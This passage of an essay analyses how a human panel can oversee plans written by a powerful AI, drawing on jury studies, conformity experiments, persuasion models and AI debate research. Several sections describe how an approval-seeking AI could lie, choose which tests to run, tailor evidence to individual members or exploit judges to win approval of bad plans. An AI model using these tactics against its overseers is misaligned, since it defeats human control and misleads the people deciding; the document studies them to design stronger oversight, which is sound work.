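When a jury hangs, at least one juror's doubt has lasted to the end. Of the 3,576 trials that judges described in Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaires, 5.5% ended in a hung jury. In the 1990s, the average was 6.2% in the large urban state courts that the National Center for State Courts surveyed, but rates ranged from 0.1% in one county to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Juries hang more often when the evidence is close.

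Jurors who stand alone from beginning to end seem to be rare. In both studies, slightly under half of hung juries had only one or two holdouts on the final vote, but Kalven and Zeisel concluded from the first ballots that such holdouts had usually started with more jurors on their side. In the NCSC study, only two of the hung juries whose first ballots were known had begun with a strong majority.

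Most jurors who privately disagree with the majority go along with it. Waters and Hans (2008), in *A Jury of One*, used questionnaires that asked 3,497 jurors in 367 of the NCSC trials what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". By the researchers' most cautious measure, 38% of juries had at least one member whose private verdict conflicted with the jury's. Of the 351 jurors who privately disagreed, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out until the jury hung. Among those who favoured acquittal, 35% held out, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction.

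Some of the 269 may have given the opinion they held before deliberating, or followed the law even though they thought the verdict unfair. Others were probably persuaded, at least in part. As a group, the 269 were less certain than other jurors, and over 40% said they had changed their minds during deliberation. But they reported having somewhat less time to express their views than jurors in the majority did.

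Suppose lone doubters on the example panel give way 65% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, the single-refusal rule lets through about 3.2% of bad plans instead of 1.4%, and refuses about 23% of good plans instead of 35%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false veto, the loss over 1,000 plans rises from 455 units to about 525, still much less than the loss from refusing everything. The calculation probably overstates the panel's performance, because many of the jurors who held out had allies, and it ignores plans that two or more members doubted at first.

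### How often juries are right

Researchers rarely know whether a defendant was guilty, so they often compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison for the NCSC trials. Leaving out hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases, close to the 80% in Kalven and Zeisel's earlier study. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

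Agreement is not the same as accuracy, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness may make the same mistake. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out what the agreement rate can reveal. Suppose the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

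*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If this equals 0.77, *p* is about 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.89 for Kalven and Zeisel's cases. (A value of 0.13 would also fit the NCSC figure, but judges and juries would then nearly always be wrong.)

Spencer argues that 87% is probably an overestimate of jury accuracy. If judge and jury tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. And if judges are more accurate than juries, the juries must be less accurate than the calculation assumes. For example, if judges are right 10 percentage points more often, the estimate for juries falls to 82%.

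He also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence to separate the two kinds of error. In one version of this model, juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, with standard errors of 7 and 3 percentage points. As miss and false-veto rates, both are higher than the 20% and 10% assumed for a single panel member. Yet most of these juries had twelve members, who all had to agree. If twelve people each had a 20% chance of wrongly voting to convict, and their errors were independent, they would almost never all convict an innocent person.

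The four courts were not a representative sample, and the model infers guilt from patterns of agreement. It also cannot separate the effects of discussion from those of misleading evidence. But it gives good reason to doubt that requiring unanimity brings real groups anywhere near the error rates calculated for independent voters.

### The value of one ally

People sometimes go along with a majority even when they can see it is wrong. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of seven to nine students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group had secretly agreed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those rounds. About a quarter of the real subjects never gave way. Of those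 who gave way, some concluded that their eyes had deceived them, while others suspected the majority was wrong but repeated its answer anyway.

Subjects went along with a single opponent 3.6% of the time, with two opponents 13.6% of the time, and with three 31.8% of the time. Majorities larger than three had little further effect. A lone doubter might therefore feel about as much pressure on a panel of four as on a panel of twelve.

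One truthful partner cut the subjects' errors to a quarter of their previous rate. Even when the partner chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice, the subjects made errors only 9% of the time. But if the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the subjects then conformed about as often as people who had never had a partner.

More recent work suggests that this pressure extends beyond American students in the 1950s. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern in *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. On political questions, people conformed 38% of the time. They also describe an earlier study, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, in which 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local issue after discussing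 it in a group, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view.

A larger panel gives a doubter a better chance of having an ally. If one person in ten would notice a particular flaw, the chance that at least two members notice it is 15% on a panel of seven and 34% on a panel of twelve.

### Facts that only one member knows

Some doubts arise only when members put together what they know. Suppose one panel member learns that a plan to end a famine would give a company most of the world's grain stores, and another learns that the company's contracts never expire. Neither fact may seem alarming by itself. The single-refusal rule can't help until discussion brings the two facts together, because before then no one doubts the plan.

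Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how well groups combine information that is split among their members. Groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although their members had read all eight good points between them.

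Seven groups overcame the slanted information, and each included at least two members who favoured candidate A from the start. No lone supporter of A persuaded the others. The students tended to discuss information they all had and information that supported the candidate they already preferred.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*. Groups that shared more information performed better, but groups shared less when their members started out with different information, which is when sharing matters most. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with a financial incentive to choose well still chose the inferior option most of the time.

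Even if panel members share everything they know, those who have already formed a preference may not change their minds. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion that contained all the facts. Hardly any of them found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the choice they already preferred. A panel member who has spent a month coming to like a plan might similarly treat a colleague's warning as a minor detail.

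### How a majority grows stronger

Groups can also exaggerate a bias that most of their members share. In *Bias in Judgment* (1996), Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer asked whether groups are more biased than individuals. They concluded that the answer depends mostly on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision, and also on the group's size and the strength of the bias.

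Suppose a flattering description raises each example panel member's chance of approving a bad plan from 40% to 60%, and the members judge independently. If the majority always prevails, the panel's chance of approving the plan rises from 29% to 71%, so a bias of 20 percentage points becomes one of 42. If any member who sees the flaw can always convince the others, the panel's chance rises only from 0.2% to 2.8%.

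Majority voting doesn't always make a bias worse. If the plan is so obviously bad that flattery raises each member's chance of approving it only from 5% to 15%, the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.02% to 1.2%. The danger is greatest when members are nearly evenly divided.

Discussion can also push opinions further in the direction that most members already favour, an effect called polarisation. David Myers and Martin Kaplan found in 1976 that mock jurors became harsher after discussing cases with strong evidence of guilt and more lenient after discussing cases with weak evidence. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, support for A likewise rose from 67% before discussion to 85% afterwards when all the members had full information. In groups whose information was slanted towards B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%, even though the facts they had yet to share mostly counted against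 him.

One explanation, from Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, is that people in a discussion mostly hear new arguments for the side that already has more supporters. If six members of a panel like a plan for six different reasons, each can leave with five more. The lone doubter then faces colleagues who are more confident than when the meeting began. The same process can strengthen a panel's resistance if most members start out doubtful.

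### When discussion corrects mistakes

Discussion works much better when someone with the right answer can demonstrate it. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six. Once somebody explained the answer, the others could check it. The groups in Goeree and Yariv's voting experiment had a similar advantage, because the members knew exactly how reliable each person's information was.

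Group discussion can also improve numerical estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

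This suggests that several small panels should discuss a plan separately before anyone combines their conclusions. The organisers could ask each panel for estimates, such as how many people would lose their land, as well as a yes or no. But averaging the estimates would not remove an error that all the panels had taken from the same briefing.

A plan for the world raises some questions that have demonstrable answers and some that don't. If a contract gives one company control of the grain stores, a member who finds the clause can show it to the others. But nobody can check before the vote whether the company would abuse that control in thirty years, and whether the risk is worth taking to end a famine is a matter of judgement. According to research cited in *Shared Information Bias*, a university textbook chapter, groups' preference for information they already share is strongest on ambiguous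 questions of judgement, where members aim for agreement because they can't identify a correct answer.

Discussion is most likely to help a lone doubter who can point to a specific flaw. It may hurt one who has good reason to distrust a forecast but can't prove it wrong.

### Keeping a doubt alive until the vote

Some experimental evidence supports asking members to record their votes before they talk. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's task in 1955 and found that people who wrote down and signed their own answers before hearing anyone else's conformed much less often. An early record can also reveal disagreement that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem solvable only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong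 candidate hardly ever solved it, while groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when nobody had initially chosen the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively.

The early record should probably be anonymous. Waters and Hans found that jurors who privately favoured acquittal were more likely to hold out if their jury had used a secret ballot. But the ballot may not have been the cause, since juries with serious disagreements may be more likely to vote in secret.

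The evidence for written dissents is less direct. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups share more information when their discussions are clearly structured. The organisers could therefore ask each member to write down her worries and any facts she thinks the others may not know, then circulate the answers without names. A member who thought she was alone might discover that another member shared her doubt, and in Asch's experiments one ally was enough to remove most of the pressure. The statements would have to be short, or members might read only the ones that supported their own view.

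A panel could also appoint a critic to argue against every plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell reports that teams with such a devil's advocate chose the best solution but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the crucial facts are harder to piece together. Unlike a real doubter, the critic is also at a disadvantage because everyone knows she would have objected to any plan. She might be more useful if she had her own staff and access to evidence that the AI had not selected.

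Making the first secret ballot binding would be the surest protection, but it would also block many good plans. In the example panel, with a correlation of 0.5 and the single-refusal rule, it would stop about three bad plans in 1,000 that only one member doubted, along with nearly 160 good ones. As a compromise, the organisers could let a doubter withdraw her refusal in a second secret ballot if she explained in writing which fact or argument had changed her mind. That would be easy for someone who had misread a clause, but harder for someone who had grown tired of being outnumbered.

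## Persuasion by the AI whose plan is being judged

The panel members depend on the AI for most of what they know about its plan, so an AI that seeks approval can influence them in several ways. It might lie, for example by telling them that a company's control of the world's grain stores will end after five years, although the contracts never expire. It might report only true results but choose which tests to run, checking carefully whether the plan would end a famine but not what the company would do next. Or it might set out all the facts and argue that ending the famine justifies permanent control. Training that rewards approval can push an AI towards all of these, even if its developers don't intend it.

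The members can catch that lie by reading the contracts. If the AI has chosen the tests, they need to run some of their own, and if it has argued well, they need to hear somebody argue the other side equally well. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A biased choice of tests doesn't fit either description neatly, because the members can inspect the result of every test that was run but can't see what the missing tests would have shown.

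### Choosing what the panel finds out

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can influence a perfectly rational judge without hiding or distorting anything. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict 30% if the investigation always revealed the truth.

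The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, but she still convicts because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

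A panel could be in the same position. Suppose 90% of plans are good, the panel approves only when it is at least 95% sure that a plan is good, and the AI wants every plan approved. Without an evaluation, the panel refuses everything, because 90% is not enough. The AI can work out its best evaluation as follows:

1. Every good plan should pass. Failing one would lose an approval and make a pass less convincing.
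2. Some bad plans should pass too. Call their share *q*.
3. Out of 1,000 plans, 900 good ones and 100*q* bad ones then pass. By Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a plan that passes is good with probability 900/(900 + 100*q*).
4. The panel approves if this is at least 0.95, which means that 900 ≥ 855 + 95*q*, or *q* ≤ 45/95 ≈ 0.474.

The AI can therefore get about 47% of bad plans approved while reporting every result truthfully. Of the 947 plans the panel approves, 47 are bad, which is about the 5% risk the panel was willing to take.

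Insisting on being 95% sure that a plan is good before approving it implies that approving a bad plan is 19 times as harmful as vetoing a good one, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. At that ratio, approving 47.4 bad plans does as much harm as vetoing all 900 good ones, so the evaluation leaves the panel no better off than if it had refused every plan. A perfect evaluation would have let the panel approve all the good plans and none of the bad ones.

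The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The members know how common good plans are, understand how the evaluation works, and apply Bayes's rule correctly.
- The AI chooses the evaluation before it knows the result, and then has to report the result truthfully.
- The members have no other information about the plan.
- The AI wants approval regardless of a plan's quality, and members who are exactly 95% sure approve.

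An AI that reported untruthfully could get no more bad plans approved by members this rational, provided they knew how it behaved. They would never approve a set of plans of which more than 5% were bad, so they would need at least 19 good plans for each bad one. With 900 good plans available, they would approve at most 47 bad ones. Real members are more vulnerable because they may misunderstand the evaluation. If they took a pass as proof that a plan was good, the AI could get every bad plan approved by using a test that all of them pass.

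A stricter standard lets through far fewer bad plans. The best *q* for the AI is the odds that a plan is good before the evaluation, here 9 to 1, divided by the odds the panel demands. A panel that has to be 99% sure lets through 9/99, or about 9%, of bad plans, and one that has to be 99.9% sure lets through 0.9%. Suspicion also lowers *q*. If the members believe, correctly, that half of the AI's plans are bad, the 95% standard lets through only one bad plan in 19.

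Independent information helps even more. Suppose a single member makes the decision, and she sees the AI's evaluation but can also judge the plan herself as accurately as a member of the example panel. If she doubts the plan, the odds that it is good are divided by 8, so a favourable evaluation can persuade her only if 9/(8*q) ≥ 19, which limits *q* to 5.9%. If the AI instead sought her approval only for plans she already favours, it would win approval for 83% of its plans rather than 91%. It therefore does best by giving her an evaluation that rarely favours bad plans. She then approves 5.9% of bad plans, compared with 20% if she used only her own judgement and 47% if she relied only on the AI's evaluation.

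This benefit depends on the AI not knowing what she will overlook. If it can predict her mistakes, it can design an evaluation that catches mainly the faults she would have noticed anyway, and about 25% of bad plans get through.

### Persuading a group

Adding members does not by itself improve these figures. If seven people see the same evaluation, have no other information and all need to be 95% sure, the same result convinces all of them. The AI gets 47% of bad plans approved whether the panel has one member or seven, whatever the voting rule.

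The voting rule matters when the members differ. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely futures. In each future, a proposal benefits one voter by 1.1 and harms each of the others by 1. Each voter expects to lose 0.3 on average, so without more information all three refuse. If they knew which future was coming, the two losers would refuse.

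But a politician who wants the proposal to pass can commission a study that truthfully identifies one voter who will not be the winner. If the study rules out voter C, voters A and B each have an even chance of winning. The proposal is then worth 0.05 to each of them on average, so they outvote C. The same happens whichever voter the study rules out, so the proposal always passes, and all three voters are worse off on average than if nobody had commissioned a study.

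Unanimity prevents this because each voter approves only if she has at least a 48% chance of being the winner, and three people can't all have that chance when only one of them will win. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, compared with no evidence, the politician's choice of evidence never makes a majority of voters better off under simple majority rule and never makes any voter worse off under unanimity.

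A stricter rule also forces the AI to provide better evidence. Suppose four members need to be 95% sure and the other three need to be 99% sure. Under majority rule, the AI only has to satisfy the first four, and 47% of bad plans pass, compared with 9% under the single-refusal rule, where it has to satisfy the strictest member. This is a stronger argument for unanimity than the earlier calculations, because those took the members' evidence as fixed. Alonso and Câmara show that if the voters would all agree once they knew the facts, and rank the possible futures in the same order, none of them would prefer a weaker rule to unanimity.

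The panel might instead promise to refuse any plan that the AI has not tested completely. Alonso and Câmara point out that this promise is hard to keep. Once the panel sees a very good but incomplete result, a majority may sincerely prefer to approve the plan, and the others may struggle to prove that the test was incomplete. Organisers can write a voting rule into the panel's charter much more easily than a definition of a complete test.

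The AI might also show different evidence to different members. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) find that private evidence gives the proposer no advantage under unanimity, and that adding members never helps the proposer. If all the members would benefit or lose together, the proposer does exactly as well as if it faced only the most demanding member.

In their model, under any weaker rule, a proposer who can tailor the evidence to each voter can get every proposal approved, good or bad. A strategic voter judges a proposal as if her vote were decisive. The proposer can arrange the evidence so that close votes happen almost entirely on good proposals, while bad ones pass with more votes than they need. The voter then has a reason to approve whenever the evidence she receives favours the proposal.

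A panel shouldn't take this as a forecast. A member who simply voted for what she believed would notice that she received favourable evidence about nearly every plan, so she would learn nothing from it. Bardhi and Guo note that if the voters would all agree once they pooled their evidence, they may be able to share it honestly and vote using all of it, which can make the proposer win approval less often. The obvious precaution is to let every member see whatever the AI shows to any of them.

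Even a very large electorate has no guaranteed protection against a persuader. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) study large majority votes in which a version of Condorcet's theorem would normally hold. They prove that a persuader who gives voters additional information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, without knowing much about the voters. Other equilibria may be better for the voters, so the result does not show that the persuader will succeed.

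All these models assume that members absorb the evidence without effort. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) assumes that studying a proposal takes effort, which is closer to the position of a panel faced with thousands of pages. A sponsor can then win over a whole group by persuading a few of its members. The sponsor gives the detailed report to one person, and if she approves after studying it, colleagues with similar interests follow her without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

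The sponsor prefers to start with the friendliest member whose opinion will still influence the others. An enthusiast's approval would not sway her colleagues, because they know she would approve without reading the report.

In this model, adding a second member with a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose half of all potential members would study the report and then approve 40% of the time, while the other half would refuse if deciding alone but would trust a colleague who had studied it. A single member chosen at random approves 20% of the time. Two random members who must both agree approve 30% of the time, because a pair is more likely to include someone who will study the report. Bardhi and Guo attribute the difference between this result and their own to the effort of investigating.

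Some of those extra approvals could be for good plans. But one member's mistake could spread to the whole panel, and the AI may choose which member to convince. The panel's organisers can reduce this danger by deciding for themselves who studies each part of the plan and by paying at least two members to study each part separately.

### How persuasive AI is

In the economic models, words persuade only through the evidence they convey. Real people also respond to argument, and by 2026 AI systems were better at arguing in text than the most skilled people researchers had tested against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

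In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell them which. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

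The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, but they were not significantly more persuasive than before.

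AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims, down from about 37. Across the experiments, the number of such claims was closely related to how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A panel's staff should therefore check the AI's factual claims before the members hear them, since members may not notice a lie during the conversation.

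In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The changes in opinion mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

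AI persuades people much less when it has to argue covertly during ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, it began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which the AI argued openly against their view.

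The covert campaign changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason was that four in ten users in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic conversations. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, because Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among users who received the covert arguments, which were usually brief. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

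### From changed opinions to approved plans

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in these studies have not appeared in the real world. A plausible explanation, from Velez and colleagues, is that people seldom hold long political conversations with a chatbot. This gives little reassurance about a panel, because its members have to discuss the plan with the AI, or at least read its case, until they understand it. Their situation is much more like the open conversation than the covert campaign. The covert result is more relevant to the months before the review, when members may be using the same AI for everyday work.

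Panel members would have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They would know that the AI was arguing for its own plan, would have staff to check its claims, and would have far more than 14 minutes to think. They would also take the decision more seriously than a survey question. But people already know something about taxes or public health, whereas panel members might know almost nothing about the plan except what the AI told them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

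Knowing that an argument comes from an AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.

The label might even make people less resistant to persuasion in a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed,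 so they saw little point in trying to change it.

More specific warnings may work better. Velez and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 whose titles report that people find AI less persuasive when they think it is politically biased, and that brief teaching about AI helps protect them. Organisers could tell members that the AI is trying to get its plan approved, and could require each member to send it written objections. Writing objections would at least make members argue back, which Tomaino's participants neglected to do.

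None of these effects translates directly into a rate of approving bad plans, but the example panel shows how much a moderate effect could matter. Suppose the AI's arguments raise each member's chance of approving a bad plan by 21 percentage points, from 20% to 41%. If the members still judge independently, a majority approves 31% of bad plans instead of 3.3%. Under the single-refusal rule, the panel approves about 1 in 510 instead of 1 in 78,000. Shared errors would probably make the true approval rate under that rule much higher.

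Since persuasion fades, organisers could also end the AI's contact with the members some time before the vote. There is little reason to expect much from a delay of a week or two, because the follow-up measured opinions only after several months. A delay might also make members forget sound explanations along with misleading ones.

### Opposed AI advisers

The main response to this problem is to give the panel a second AI that argues against the plan. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers and point out each other's flaws, and a person decides between them.

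In theory, the second AI can help if it wants the plan refused and can also run any test it likes, as long as it reports the result truthfully. The evaluation that got 47% of bad plans approved left the panel exactly 95% sure that the plans it approved were good, so a little bad news would now make it refuse most of them. The first AI would then have to provide stronger evidence. Whenever the panel is left unsure, one side can gain by revealing more, so the process stops only when the panel knows whether the plan is good. In practice, no test can reveal everything about a plan for the world, and perhaps neither AI knows whether the plan is good.

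*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments with debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But another study that year found that without a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly.

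Later studies used topics on which judges start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

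Carro and colleagues tested judges on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. The share of human judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterward. With a single adviser, equally likely to defend the true or the false statement, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

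This result supports giving the panel an opposing adviser, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If each member of a seven-person panel independently approved 42.4% of bad plans, a majority vote would approve 34% of them. Debate would be a clear improvement on hearing only from the proposer, but these judges would still be less accurate than the members assumed in the example.

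The same study also tested groups of three to seven judges, which makes it closer to a deliberating panel than the persuasion experiments are. Human groups did best with weighted voting, which counts some votes more than others, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In deliberating panels whose members resembled each other, minorities that started with the right answer gave way more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models would be risky, because debate made some models more accurate and seemed to make others less accurate.

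Opposed advisers are most useful when they really are opposed and know different things. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same fault. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite evidence that AIs trained to debate can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. One paper they discuss argues that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors, and that a varied jury might reduce this danger.

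An adviser whose job is to get plans refused will also argue against good ones. In the debate experiments, one of the two statements was always true, so the judges had a correct answer to find. Debate, like discussion among the members, should therefore work better on narrow questions that evidence can settle than on questions of value. The organisers could break the plan into as many narrow questions as possible, give both advisers the same length limit, and have the members answer these questions before judging the whole plan.

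The people running the panel could also test in advance whether debate helps its members. Members could review some practice plans with only the proposer's case and others with an opposing adviser's case as well, without knowing which plans had faults. If they refused more bad plans after a debate but also many more good ones, the opposing adviser might have made them more cautious without making them better at telling good plans from bad.

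## What a panel can be led to accept when the AI writes the proposals

Panel members may end up with a poor plan even if they understand it perfectly and the AI can't mislead them, because the AI decides which plan they vote on. Political scientists have studied the same situation in legislatures and referendums, where one side writes the proposal and the other can only accept or reject it.

### Which plans can pass

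In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body who must agree before the status quo can change. Under the single-refusal rule, all seven members of the example panel are veto players. Under majority rule, only the panel as a whole is a veto player, because no single member's agreement is required.

Tsebelis calls the set of plans that could replace the status quo its winset. Suppose plans differ in two respects, such as land use and cost, so that each plan is a point on a graph. Each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two plans is closer to it. She accepts any plan inside the circle that is centred on her ideal point and passes through the status quo. Under the single-refusal rule, the winset is the area where all the members' circles overlap.

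Each new member adds a circle, so the overlap can shrink or stay the same but can't grow. It also tends to shrink as the members' ideals move apart. If three members' ideals form a triangle with the status quo inside it, the circles don't overlap. Any change would move the outcome further from at least one member's ideal, so the panel rejects every proposal.

A new member whose ideal lies between those of the existing members makes no difference to the winset. Tsebelis (2000) proves this in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* by assuming the opposite:

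1. Suppose all the existing members prefer some plan to the status quo, but the new member doesn't.
2. Draw the line between the plan and the status quo, then a second line that crosses it at right angles halfway along. People on the plan's side of the second line are closer to the plan, and people on the other side are closer to the status quo.
3. The existing members' ideals must all be on the plan's side, while the new member's ideal is not.
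4. But her ideal lies between theirs, so it must be on the same side. The supposition is therefore false.

Seven members who want the same thing thus restrict the AI no more than one of them would. This assumes that they all understand the plan. If they don't, one member might notice a harm that the others had missed, such as a poisoned aquifer.

Whether a small winset is desirable depends on how good the status quo is. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that a government that can't change policy is more likely to fall, and that judges and officials may start making the decisions instead. A panel that never agreed to anything might lose its veto too, as the Last Judge did when its team switched it off. Ganghof (2003) notes that veto player theory assumes anyone with a veto will use it to further her interests.

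### The advantage of writing the only proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out which of the acceptable proposals voters would get. In its model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, puts a single figure to a vote. Voters can only accept or reject that figure, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed.

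Suppose a scale measures control over the world's grain supply, from disorder at the low end to one company controlling everything at the high end. The status quo is 0, the panel's ideal is 3 and the AI's ideal is 10. The panel is as far from its ideal at 6 as it is at 0, so it accepts any plan up to 6, assuming members approve when they are indifferent. The AI therefore proposes 6, and the panel gains nothing by approving, even though the AI could have proposed 3.

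In general, when the status quo *s* is below the panel's ideal *v*, the panel accepts anything from *s* to 2*v* − *s*. The table shows this range for several status quos.

| Status quo | Highest plan the panel accepts | What the AI proposes | Distance from the panel's ideal if it refuses | Distance if it approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
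| −10 | 16 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

The veto is still worth something. With a status quo of 0, the AI would have imposed 10 if the panel had no veto. But the veto only protects the members from an outcome worse than the one they would get by refusing, and it doesn't get them a good outcome by their own standards.

The error rates calculated earlier don't measure this loss. A plan at 5.9 counts as good because fully informed members would accept it. A panel that made no misses or false vetoes could therefore approve such plans every time and get almost no benefit from any of them.

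Romer and Rosenthal also found that a worse status quo gives the proposer more power. If the members expect a rival's AI to leave the world at −4, they will accept anything up to 10, so the AI gets exactly what it wants. If they think this has an even chance of happening, refusing leaves them 5 points from their ideal on average, so they will accept anything up to 8.

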